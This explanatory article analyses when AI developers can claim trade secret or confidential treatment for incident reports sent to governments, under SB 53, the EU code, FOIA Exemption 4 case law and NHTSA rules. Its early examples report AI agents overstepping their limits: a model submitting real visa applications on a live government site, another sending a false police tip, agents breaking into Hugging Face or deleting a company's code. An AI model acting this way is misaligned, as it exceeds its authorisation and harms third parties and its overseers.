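# Trade secret claims over AI incident reports submitted to governments

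## What in an AI incident report might a developer call a trade secret?

In an AI incident report, someone, usually the developer, tells a government about an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or acted outside its limits. The company that submits the report can claim that parts of it are trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. If the claim holds, the government body can usually withhold those parts from the public.

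The events vary widely. Crashes of cars under automated driving are incidents in this sense, and so are many failures of chatbots and software agents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million financial scam that such systems helped to carry out, and a case in which one accidentally deleted all of a company's code. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that the developer Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy would not load, the model went to the State Department's live website, found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that the episode had not compromised its systems. Anthropic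 itself told the government what had happened.

### What a report contains

Governments have no common form for incident reports, and their requirements can differ widely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories send a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the kind of harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

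| Item | California (SB 53) | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Required | Start and end dates |
| What happened | A "short and plain statement" | The chain of events that led to the incident |
| System | Only whether the incident involved internal use of a model | The model and version, with material on its part in the event |
| Harm and victims | Only so far as they explain why the event qualifies | Required |
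| Response | Not required | What the company has done or plans to do, and what it advises the authorities to do |
| Root cause | Not required | Required in the final report, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident |
| Failed safeguards | Not required | Required in the final report |
| Related near misses | Not required | Required in the final report if monitoring has shown a pattern |

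A developer that answers only California's questions reveals little that a competitor could use. Providing the information in the lower rows of the table could reveal more. To explain a root cause, engineers may have to describe how they instructed the model, which tools it could access, what their monitoring software was designed to detect and why it missed the behavior. Most of the plausible trade secret claims will concern these details.

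Many reports are also voluntary, so the company decides what to include. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defense, includes notifying the government among ten voluntary practices. A company may have to report an event in one place but not in another. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

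### The definition, element by element

Two definitions dominate US law, and they are nearly the same. The federal definition is in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code. Congress revised it in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which also let owners sue in federal court. Most states work from the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. Seven states have adopted the original 1979 version, and forty more have adopted the version with the 1985 amendments.

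Both definitions start with the type of information, and this step excludes very little. The federal definition covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information in any medium, from formulas and prototypes to procedures and code. It also requires an owner, someone with rightful title to the secret or a license in it. The instructions that Anthropic's staff wrote for the practice form would easily meet both requirements. Anthropic could not claim the State Department's finding about the department's own systems, even if it repeated the finding in a report, because Anthropic never owned it.

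The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, lists three separate tests for a trade secret: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has economic value because it is secret.

Whether information is secret depends on who already knows it. Before 2016, information could not be a trade secret under the federal definition if "the public" knew it or could readily find it out. Congress replaced "the public" with a narrower group, people who could obtain economic value from disclosing or using the information. The uniform act has the same rule, and its drafters' comment gives the example of a method of casting metal. If foundries know the method, it is not a trade secret, even if few people outside the trade have heard of it. By the same reasoning, a failure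 that every large AI laboratory has already seen in its own models is not secret merely because newspapers have never covered it. The precise rule a developer's monitor uses to flag suspicious activity could well be secret, but the arrival of 20 visa applications at the State Department is not, because the department has them and Anthropic has announced them. Outsiders will often have evidence of incidents involving AI agents, since an agent that gets out of its test environment tends to leave traces on other people's computers.

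Behavior that outsiders could reproduce by experimenting with a product on sale is a harder case. Reverse engineering is a lawful way to learn a secret, but the drafters' comment does not treat information as readily ascertainable if the reverse engineering would be long and expensive. A flaw that took a specialist team months to isolate may therefore qualify as a trade secret, unlike one that any customer can trigger in an afternoon.

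To be a trade secret, information must have economic value because it is kept from others who could profit from it. Information about what does not work can have this value. The drafters' comment gives the example of lengthy and expensive research proving that a certain process will not work, which could save a competitor the same trouble. Incident reports largely record things that did not work, so they can contain similar findings. Suppose a developer spends weeks testing explanations for an incident and establishes that a particular training method makes agents ignore their task limits. The root cause analysis containing that result plausibly meets the requirement, because a rival could use it without repeating the research. The date of the incident does not meet it, since no competitor can build anything with a date.

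Embarrassing information is a less clear case. News of a serious failure may drive a developer's customers to a rival. Because both statutes use the word "disclosure", the developer could argue that the rival has obtained value from the disclosure of the information. This argument is weak because the loss comes from buyers learning the truth about a product, while the drafters' own examples concern know-how that a competitor could use.

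A company must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. According to the commentary in the WIPO copy, courts have accepted telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to a plant, and do not require extreme or unduly expensive precautions. A company can lose protection through carelessness, advertising or publication. A developer would meet this test for the code of a monitoring tool if only a small security team could open it. It would probably fail the test for a transcript of the agent's actions that it emailed to an affected company without asking that company to keep the contents private.

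Whether a developer can claim part of an incident report as a trade secret often depends on how detailed it is. Developers often treat source code, algorithms, data sets and training materials as trade secrets (Kilic 2024, *Into Uncharted Waters*). Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, adds that "nuts and bolts" information is easier to claim than general description, because a competitor can copy it directly. One report can easily contain both, sometimes in the same paragraph. It might give a general description, such as "The model went to the live website when the practice form failed to load", along with nuts and bolts information, such as the full text of the model's instructions and the list of its permissions.

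### Confidential commercial information

US agencies may withhold confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets. This wider category, which agencies often call confidential business information, covers material about a company's business that the company keeps private, whether or not it would pass every test above. An incident report might state how many business customers were using the affected version of a model, or when the company planned to put it back on sale. The number of customers might be of no use to a competitor, and so fail the test of economic value, but it could still count as confidential commercial information if the developer never tells outsiders such figures. The name of a public body that received a false message from the model would not count, since it reveals nothing about the developer's business and the recipient is free to talk.

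For this reason, a developer that fails to show that a passage is a trade secret may still keep it out of public view. Conversely, meeting the definition of a trade secret in Title 18 does not by itself settle what an agency may release. Congress wrote that definition for prosecutions and lawsuits over stolen secrets, and the same chapter of the U.S. Code states that it does not affect otherwise lawful disclosure by government employees under the Freedom of Information Act.

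### The laws that open government records

The Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason. The agency must release the records unless an exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency generally has to black out that part and release the rest. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can sue in federal court. FOIA covers only records that agencies hold, so requesters cannot use it to get details that the developer never submitted.

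FOIA does not cover state governments. Each state has its own public records law for state and local bodies, with its own exemptions, and a legislature can exempt a whole class of documents. California exempted reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers who limit access in this way to explain what interest they are protecting. The Legislature did not mention trade secrets in its finding, which was that releasing the reports could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident."

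### Three questions that people confuse

"The report is confidential" can mean that the developer withheld a detail from the government, that the government will not release the detail to the public, or that the government will not share it with anyone else. These are separate legal questions, and SB 53 treats each differently.

A trade secret claim usually does not entitle a developer to withhold details from the government. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they must publish on their websites, but that provision does not cover the incident reports they send to the state. Signatories of the EU code may redact a serious incident report only as far as other EU law requires. Developers can still omit many details because the form requires so little. A "short and plain statement" can be complete and truthful without quoting the model's instructions. Where reporting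 is voluntary, a company can choose to leave them out.

California exempts the entire report from public disclosure, including its date and other facts that nobody could call a trade secret, and the developer does not have to make a claim. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), accordingly describes the reporting portal as a place to submit reports "confidentially." From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents, omitting anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish that report. Under FOIA, exemptions apply to individual passages, so the definitions matter much more.

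Under SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and other factors. The list does not include rival developers. GovAI points out that the EU also does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry. If California forwards a report to a federal agency, the agency's copy is a federal record, so requests for it fall under FOIA and its exemptions, not under state law.

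### Who wants the information, and why developers object

Journalists want to know what happened and whether the company and the government responded properly. They have learned little from the reports so far. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Researchers want enough technical detail to test whether other models fail in the same way. Hoefer adds that standards bodies could learn which precautions work and that insurers want to know which controls reduce risk. Outsiders cannot always say in advance which details they need. Hattingh makes this point about training data, comparing it to an ingredient that is found to be toxic only after the manufacturer discloses it.

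Rival developers may read an incident report because they run similar agents behind similar safeguards and need to fix the same weakness. They may also want to avoid paying for research that the reporting company has already paid for, and the same page can serve both purposes.

Victims mostly ask about timing and responsibility. In another episode that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. Those dates matter to the people affected, but they seem to be of little use to a competitor.

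A developer may fear that rivals will copy its methods, that attackers will learn which safeguards are weak, that customers will leave, or that lawyers will use its own words against it. Trade secret law is concerned with the first fear. Security may justify withholding information on other grounds, as it did for the California Legislature. The fear of lawsuits is probably the most awkward, because a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that this information is valuable both to people trying to prevent the next incident and to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Signatories of the EU code recognize that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure a company about reporting but does not make an account of who knew what, and when, a trade secret.

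## When can a US agency withhold business information under FOIA?

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers "commercial or financial information" that the agency got from a person, if that information is "privileged or confidential." Information that is not a trade secret must therefore be commercial or financial, come from outside the federal government, and be confidential. ("Privileged" mainly matters for communications with lawyers.) Since 2016, an agency has usually also had to show foreseeable harm from disclosure. The agency bears the burden of proof, and if a requester sues, the judge decides without deferring to the agency.

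Suppose an AI agent working for a paying customer sends thousands of messages without permission, and the developer reports the event to a federal agency. In the report, the developer writes, "Our monitoring software checked one in every twenty of the agent's sessions, and it did not check this one." The developer has never told outsiders how many sessions it checks. A journalist then asks the agency for the report.

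### Trade secrets

The term "trade secret" is much narrower under FOIA than in lawsuits over stolen secrets. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted the narrow definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* in 1983. Until then, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, courts had almost universally treated virtually any information that gave a company a competitive advantage as a trade secret. The D.C. Circuit limited the term to a secret and commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make or process goods for trade, and that results from "either innovation or substantial effort." The information must also relate directly to the production process. The Tenth Circuit adopted this definition in 1990, reasoning that the broader one would leave nothing for the rest of Exemption 4 to cover.

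Courts have accepted technical blueprints and drug formulas as trade secrets under this exemption, but not general information about a product's characteristics or performance. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that information held by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, about airbags' features and performance was not a trade secret because it described the end product, not how manufacturers made it.

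An account of what an AI agent did during an incident resembles the airbag information, while the method for training the model is closer to a drug formula. Research showing that a training method fails can be a trade secret in an ordinary lawsuit, but it fits the FOIA definition poorly because a developer does not make anything with a method it has abandoned. The sentence about monitoring probably doesn't meet the definition either, because it describes how the developer supervised a product already in use, and choosing to check one session in twenty may not have taken much innovation or effort.

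### Commercial or financial information

For a long time, agencies had little trouble showing that information was commercial. In *Public Citizen*, the D.C. Circuit gave the word its ordinary meaning and held that records are commercial if the submitter has a "commercial interest" in them. It treated documentation of products' health and safety experience as commercial, a precedent that helps AI developers. The same court later accepted that safety reports about nuclear power plants were commercial, partly because disclosure could materially affect the fortunes of the utilities that ran them.

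The word "commercial" has always had some limits. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that records of medical emergencies aboard airliners were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that did not "naturally flow from commercial flight operations." A journalist could not easily use this reasoning to challenge an AI developer's claim if the developer's product itself caused the harm.

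Courts have recently begun to examine more closely whether the information an agency withholds is "commercial." Deepa Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) cites a 2023 D.C. Circuit decision about pentobarbital, a drug that the federal Bureau of Prisons used in executions. A watchdog group asked for records of how the Bureau bought the drug, and the Bureau withheld anything that could identify its suppliers. The trial judge accepted that the suppliers might lose business because of bad publicity. The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling because information must be commercial "in and of itself," and the prospect of commercial damage from public scrutiny is not enough. This is in tension with the court's earlier reasoning about the nuclear reports, so developers will probably cite the nuclear case and journalists the pentobarbital case.

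The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in July 2025. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organization, had asked the Department of Labor for federal contractors' reports on the number of employees they had by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The Department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports from the 4,141 that did. Five of the objecting companies served as test cases. One of them, Allied Universal, which sells security guards' working hours, argued that the number of guards it employs reveals how much it can sell.

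In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, the court ordered the Department to release the reports. Judge Anthony Johnstone (2025) wrote that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Prices, customer lists and descriptions of the goods on sale qualify. The number of guards at Allied Universal did not, because the company's sales also depend on schedules, wages and overhead costs that the reports omitted, which made the connection to its trade too indirect. However, Johnstone rejected the trial judge's view that information must have commercial value to count as commercial. An agency therefore does not have to show that information is valuable, but it cannot rely on the damage that disclosure might do to sales.

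The imagined sentence is a close case under these decisions. The developer would argue that monitoring is part of the service it sells, so the sentence describes that service. The journalist would reply that the sentence describes internal supervision, much like a corporate compliance program. Judges have disagreed about whether information on compliance programs is commercial. According to the Department of Justice, a judge in Washington found in 2018 that information about how a corporation carried out its program was commercial, while a judge in New York declined in 2021 to find that information about Volkswagen's program was. If the court sides with the journalist here, the agency must release the sentence and the remaining tests do not matter. The rest of the example assumes the court sides with the developer.

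### Information obtained from a person

In this part of the law, "person" includes companies, state governments and foreign agencies, but not federal agencies. A report that California forwarded to the federal government would therefore still count as coming from a person. The information may also concern someone other than the company that sent it, such as a customer whose business plans appear in a developer's report.

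Exemption 4 does not cover information that an agency generated itself, because the information must be obtained from a person. In a 1969 court case, the Veterans Administration had tested hearing aids with its own staff and equipment, so the results did not come from a person, even though the hearing aids did. By the same logic, the exemption probably does not cover measurements that government evaluators make when they test a model after an incident.

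It is harder to tell what an agency can withhold when its officials write about information that a company gave them. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes, a passengers' group asked for documents that the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on in recertifying the aircraft. The trial court allowed the agency to withhold some of its own comments because they included information from Boeing or would let readers infer it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2023. Courts might likewise allow an agency to withhold the parts of its analysis of an AI incident that repeat what the developer wrote.

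### Confidentiality before 2019

FOIA does not define "confidential," and most of the history of Exemption 4 is a dispute over this word. From 1974 the leading case was *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, in which the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future, or to substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. Later courts also protected information whose release would make a government program less effective.

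*Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA* (Varadarajan, 2021) explains that courts applying this test counted harm from competitors using the information as competitive harm, but not damage to a company's reputation. In 1987, for example, the insurer CNA tried to block the release of records about its hiring and promotion of women and minorities. The D.C. Circuit rejected its arguments that bad publicity and low employee morale would cause competitive harm. But the same court later protected some itemized prices in government contracts because rivals could use them in the next round of bidding.

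The D.C. Circuit narrowed its *National Parks* test in 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The case concerned the nuclear safety reports mentioned above, which came from a nonprofit institute whose members were power companies. The court kept the test for information that companies had to submit. Commercial information that a company volunteered would count as confidential if the company did not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The majority worried that companies would otherwise stop volunteering information.

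Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. She argued that a company could now make information confidential merely by keeping it from the public long enough to establish a custom, and that judges would no longer check whether the custom was reasonable. Most other federal appeals courts did not adopt the distinction between required and voluntary submissions.

### Argus Leader

The Supreme Court replaced these tests in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, was investigating fraud in the federal food stamp program. It asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all participating stores and how much food stamp money each had received annually over five years. The Department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts.

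The Department of Agriculture first argued that another federal statute protected the amounts, but lost on appeal. It then turned to Exemption 4. The trial judge heard two days of testimony and found the predictions of competitive harm too speculative, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019). The Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, joined the case to appeal in its place. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for South Dakota and nearby states, affirmed the order to release the amounts.

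The Supreme Court reversed that decision on June 24, 2019, in an opinion Justice Gorsuch wrote for six justices. The majority looked for the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress enacted FOIA. Dictionaries of the period defined it as "private" or "secret," and none mentioned competitive harm. The majority said the judges in *National Parks* had erred by consulting records of congressional debate before the words of the statute.

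The newspaper offered three other reasons to keep the harm test. It first argued that "confidential commercial information" was a legal term of art that implied substantial competitive harm. The majority answered that this phrase does not appear in Exemption 4, and that the newspaper had produced it by rearranging the text. The newspaper also argued that Congress had approved the test by using similar language in later statutes, but the majority replied that those statutes were not evidence of what Congress meant in 1966. Finally, the newspaper relied on the principle that courts should read FOIA exemptions narrowly. The majority said it had no license to give an exemption "anything but a fair reading."

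The Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government "under an assurance of privacy." The grocers met both conditions because they did not publish the amounts and the government had long promised to keep them private.

A submitter must always show that it keeps the information private, since it is hard to call information confidential if its owner shares it freely. But by saying "at least", the Court left open whether private information loses its protection when the government has not promised to keep it private. This matters for AI incident reports because a developer may have to send an urgent report to an agency that has never received one and has no policy on keeping it private.

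Justice Breyer, with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the *National Parks* test demanded too much, so no member of the Court defended it. He would have added a milder condition, that release must cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, and not just embarrassment. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the opinions, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, he argued that the public uses FOIA to obtain what it cannot find elsewhere, so a company's secrecy alone cannot justify withholding information. He also objected that a law for examining the relationship between government and business should not stop working "whenever government and business wish it so."

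The majority regarded this as a policy argument. It replied that Congress had sought a "workable balance" between disclosure and other interests, which may include giving companies enough assurance to cooperate with federal programs and supply vital information. Mark Fenster noted in SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption* (2019) that the majority never mentioned the newspaper's fraud investigation, which would now have to continue without the data.

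### How agencies apply the decision

The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, which the Department last updated in November 2022, turns the decision into three questions for agencies:

1. Does the submitter customarily keep the information private or closely held? If not, it is not confidential.
2. Did the government expressly or implicitly assure the submitter of confidentiality when it received the information? If so, the information is confidential.
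3. If there was no assurance, did the government indicate at the time that it would disclose the information? If it did, the information is normally not confidential. If it gave no indication either way, the information is confidential.

If the government was silent about confidentiality, the last step resolves the question the Supreme Court left open in the submitter's favor. The Department's advice does not bind courts, and they have divided on the question. Judges in Washington have treated the lack of an assurance of confidentiality as only one factor, while several others have assumed, without deciding, that an assurance is necessary.

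To answer the first question, courts look at evidence such as limits on who can open a file, confidentiality agreements and markings on documents. They generally expect sworn statements with specific facts. An agency's impression of what an industry considers private is not enough. If the developer in the example had published its one-in-twenty rate in a safety document, its claim would fail.

The wording of an agency's reporting form can also affect whether the agency can later withhold a report. In 2021 a California court found that applicants for a federal farm loan had no assurance of confidentiality, because the application form referred them to FOIA and the Privacy Act. The court read this as a warning that the government might disclose some information. An incident reporting form could weaken the case for withholding in the same way, or strengthen it by promising secrecy.

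### Foreseeable harm

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA out of concern that some agencies were overusing its exemptions. An agency may now withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. This foreseeable harm requirement applies to requests made after June 30, 2016. The request in *Argus Leader* was older, and the Supreme Court did not mention the requirement.

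Courts disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 a federal court in northern California said that it was the privacy of the information itself. On this reading, an agency that has proved confidentiality has also proved harm, because disclosure always destroys privacy. The judge did not want to use the 2016 amendment to bring back the competitive harm test that the Supreme Court had just rejected. The same year, in a case about border wall contracts, a federal court in Washington, D.C. instead required agencies to explain how disclosure would cause genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests, and so discourage others from submitting similar information.

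The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, addressed the dispute in 2022. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records about Sarepta's muscular dystrophy drug. FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended against approving the drug because of deficiencies in Sarepta's studies, but a senior official overruled them. The FDA gave Seife about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports. Seife accepted that Exemption 4 covered the redacted parts and argued only that the FDA had not shown that releasing them would cause enough harm.

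In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), Judge Chin wrote for the court that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so an agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests. The court rejected the California reading because it would leave no effect for the foreseeable-harm requirement, which Congress added in 2016 for cases in which an exemption applies but disclosure would do no harm. The court's reading is better because the Supreme Court had interpreted one word in Exemption 4, which does not cancel a separate duty that Congress placed elsewhere in the statute.

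Seife still lost because the court found that the FDA and Sarepta had explained the likely commercial harm in reasonable detail, and that the harm did not have to be substantial. The court added that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure might serve public health. A journalist who wants an AI incident report therefore cannot overcome Exemption 4 merely by showing that the information would help prevent another incident.

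As of early 2024, the Second Circuit was the only appeals court to have ruled on the dispute, according to Varadarajan. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did not need to address it in the 2025 case about contractors, because it had already found the information was not commercial.

Agencies may also be able to withhold business information without showing foreseeable harm. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, forbids federal employees to disclose many kinds of business information unless the law authorizes them to. If the Act covers a passage, an agency can argue that it need not show harm because the law prohibits disclosure. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* broadened the exemption, and courts have not settled whether the Act still covers all of it. If it does, the foreseeable harm requirement will rarely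 matter for business information.

### The example under the old and new tests

If the developer keeps its monitoring rate private and the agency's form promises confidentiality, whether the agency can withhold the rate depends on which rule the court applies. Under the rules before 2019, it also depends on whether the law required the developer to report.

| Rule | Required report | Voluntary report |
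|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Release | Release, unless companies would probably stop reporting |
| *Critical Mass* (1992), in the D.C. Circuit | Release | Withhold |
| *Argus Leader* (2019), without a separate harm test | Withhold | Withhold |
| *Argus Leader* and foreseeable harm, as in *Seife* | Withhold only if the agency shows commercial harm | Withhold only if the agency shows commercial harm |

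Under *National Parks*, the agency would have had to show that competitors were likely to use the figure to substantially harm the developer. A rival might save some money by copying the rate, or advertise that it checks more sessions. These effects are possible but hard to prove, and the trial judge in *Argus Leader* rejected similar predictions about grocers as speculative. Customers might also leave because the monitoring seems inadequate, but courts did not count that kind of harm. Release would not have made required reports harder for the government to obtain, because developers would still have had to file them.

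After *Argus Leader*, a figure in an incident report is confidential if the developer keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. The change is greatest for required reports, because the D.C. Circuit had used a similar test for voluntary reports since 1992.

Under *Seife*, the agency would need specific evidence of harm, and courts have accepted such evidence for comparable information. In 2021 a judge in Washington allowed the Justice Department to withhold a report that described a bank's technology for detecting financial crime, partly because the details could give competitors an unfair advantage. There is a good chance that the agency could also withhold a full description of the developer's monitoring software. The case for withholding only the one-in-twenty figure is weaker, because the figure reveals nothing about how the software works.

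### Does the new test protect more than trade secret law?

For four decades, courts defined business secrets more narrowly under FOIA than in ordinary trade secret lawsuits, because FOIA exists to make government open. Varadarajan argues that *Argus Leader* reversed this relationship, so FOIA may now protect more business information than trade secret law does. She considers the category of confidential information so broad now that agencies will have little reason to ask whether something is a trade secret. Ordinary trade secret cases also have limits that FOIA cases lack. They usually involve a company suing a former employee, and courts' concern for such defendants restrains companies that claim too much.

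The imagined sentence supports Varadarajan's argument. In a lawsuit over stolen secrets, the developer would have to show that the figure has economic value because others do not know it. To show that the figure is confidential under *Argus Leader*, the developer needs only evidence that it usually keeps such information private, and perhaps that the government promised to do the same. Early decisions also support her argument. The judge in the 2019 California case wrote that unless requesters could show that information was already public, or perhaps that competitors released it, agencies could "readily ward off disclosure." Varadarajan also reports that the federal workplace safety agency began withholding injury records that it had routinely released before *Argus Leader*.

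The majority's best answer is that Congress chose the word "confidential" and did not attach a harm test to it. Congress can still add one. Senators from both parties proposed restoring the substantial competitive harm standard in July 2019, but their bill failed. The majority also reasoned that companies are more likely to cooperate with the government if it protects their information, which is a stronger argument for voluntary reports than for those that developers must file.

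Varadarajan herself wrote in 2024 that courts could still limit the damage. The pentobarbital decision prevents agencies from treating every embarrassing fact as commercial, and *Seife* requires them to show some business harm. Where courts follow both, the exemption as a whole may not cover much more than trade secret law does. Her criticism is strongest where courts treat the loss of privacy as harm in itself, because a company's own habit of secrecy can then largely decide the case.

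Even a successful claim may keep only a few words secret, because the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. In the example, the agency could black out the rate, "one in every twenty", and release the rest of the sentence. The journalist would still learn that the developer checked only some of the agent's sessions and had not checked the one that went wrong.

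## How is a confidentiality claim made, decided and challenged?

A company usually claims confidentiality when it sends information to an agency, before anyone else has asked to see it. Procedures vary by agency, and NHTSA's is a useful example because the agency collects crash reports from companies with automated driving systems. Its rules are in *Part 512—Confidential Business Information* (2003), available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

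Suppose a car under automated driving hits a stopped truck, and NHTSA asks the manufacturer to explain. One paragraph on page 12 of the reply describes the test that exposed the software fault, and the manufacturer wants to keep that paragraph confidential.

### Filing the claim

The manufacturer writes "CONFIDENTIAL" at the top of page 12 and puts the paragraph in brackets. It sends NHTSA's Chief Counsel, the agency's top lawyer, the complete reply and a public version without the bracketed text. It must also substantiate its claim with reasons and evidence, and say how long it wants the protection to last. If it relies on competitive harm, for example, it has to say what the harm would be and why it would be substantial.

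Someone authorized to speak for the company then signs a certificate under penalty of perjury stating that, to the best of their knowledge, the information has never been available outside the company, apart from any exceptions they list.

The legal tests in part 512 are out of date. As of July 2026, the rules still treated required and voluntary reports differently and still included the substantial competitive harm test, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Argus Leader* in 2019. Companies can still rely on the newer test because part 512 also covers anything else that FOIA lets an agency withhold. Ford, for instance, quoted the decision in a request to NHTSA and argued that it keeps its internal processes private.

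Companies do not have to file a claim for some types of information. Manufacturers regularly send NHTSA "early warning" data that may point to defects. NHTSA's Chief Counsel has already decided that certain classes of this data, including consumer complaints and reports from dealers, are confidential.

### What Tesla tells NHTSA

NHTSA publishes many of the letters in which companies ask for confidentiality. One is Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which a company lawyer sent on November 21 with Tesla's first response to questions in an NHTSA audit. Tesla asked the agency to protect every page or tab headed "Confidential Business Information" and every file with "CBI" in its name. The letter itself does not identify individual passages or explain why each one is sensitive.

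Tesla supported its confidentiality claim by saying that it does not customarily disclose this type of information, except in confidence to lawyers, consultants and other government agencies. It said the material would show competitors how its software works, what data its vehicles capture and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. Tesla argued that competitors could use this to improve their own products and investigations without spending the large amounts of time and money otherwise needed to learn it. It added that NHTSA had given it "at least some assurances" of privacy and had long treated such information as confidential.

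These arguments are plausible for a description of Tesla's diagnostic methods but much weaker for an account of what a car did on a public road, where other people could see it. Tesla also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. The insurer CNA lost a similar argument about bad publicity in 1987.

Tesla also cited privacy as a reason to keep the submission confidential "in entirety", because it contained several full vehicle identification numbers, which could identify people. NHTSA could solve that problem by blacking out the numbers. Tesla asked for protection "in perpetuity", although details of a software version may be of little use to a competitor once Tesla has replaced that version.

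Tesla sent another *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) in December for information about 22 crashes, and a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) in March for eight more. The reasons on the first page of these two letters are worded identically and are close to those in the November letter. Tesla had already used much of this language, including the request for permanent protection, in an investigation that NHTSA opened in 2022.

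Sometimes a claim covers an entire submission. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (August 2023) recorded that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for its whole response in another investigation, so there was no public version.

In a 2016 proposal to change its rules, NHTSA complained that companies often used a "standard form letter" that asserted confidentiality without properly supporting it. At the time, it received about 300 to 500 confidentiality requests a year, some covering huge amounts of material. Two investigations, into General Motors ignition switches and Takata airbags, had together brought in more than a terabyte of data.

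### NHTSA's decision

In the example, if the manufacturer has filed its claim properly, NHTSA keeps the paragraph secret until the Chief Counsel decides, and releases only the version without it. If nobody has made a FOIA request, the Chief Counsel's only deadline is "a reasonable period of time." After a request, the limit is 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances, but the Chief Counsel can extend it for good cause or at anyone's request.

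Most agencies wait for a FOIA request before deciding whether a claim is valid. According to its 2016 proposal, NHTSA tried to answer every claim as soon as practicable, and it was the only agency in the Department of Transportation to do so. NHTSA proposed to wait for a request in most cases, as the other agencies did, but the current rules do not include that change.

If the Chief Counsel rejects the claim, the manufacturer receives written reasons and normally has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration. The disputed information stays secret in the meantime. If the manufacturer loses again, NHTSA normally waits at least another 20 working days before releasing it, which gives the manufacturer time to go to court. The agency can shorten either period if it decides in writing that the public interest requires earlier release.

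A company that wins confidential treatment may lose it later. The Chief Counsel can reverse a decision because of new facts, a change in the law or the passage of time. The NHTSA Administrator can also release confidential information about a possible defect if doing so would help carry out the law on defects and recalls. The company normally gets 20 working days' notice and a chance to comment. FOIA itself does not give NHTSA this power to put safety ahead of confidentiality.

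### When someone asks for the report

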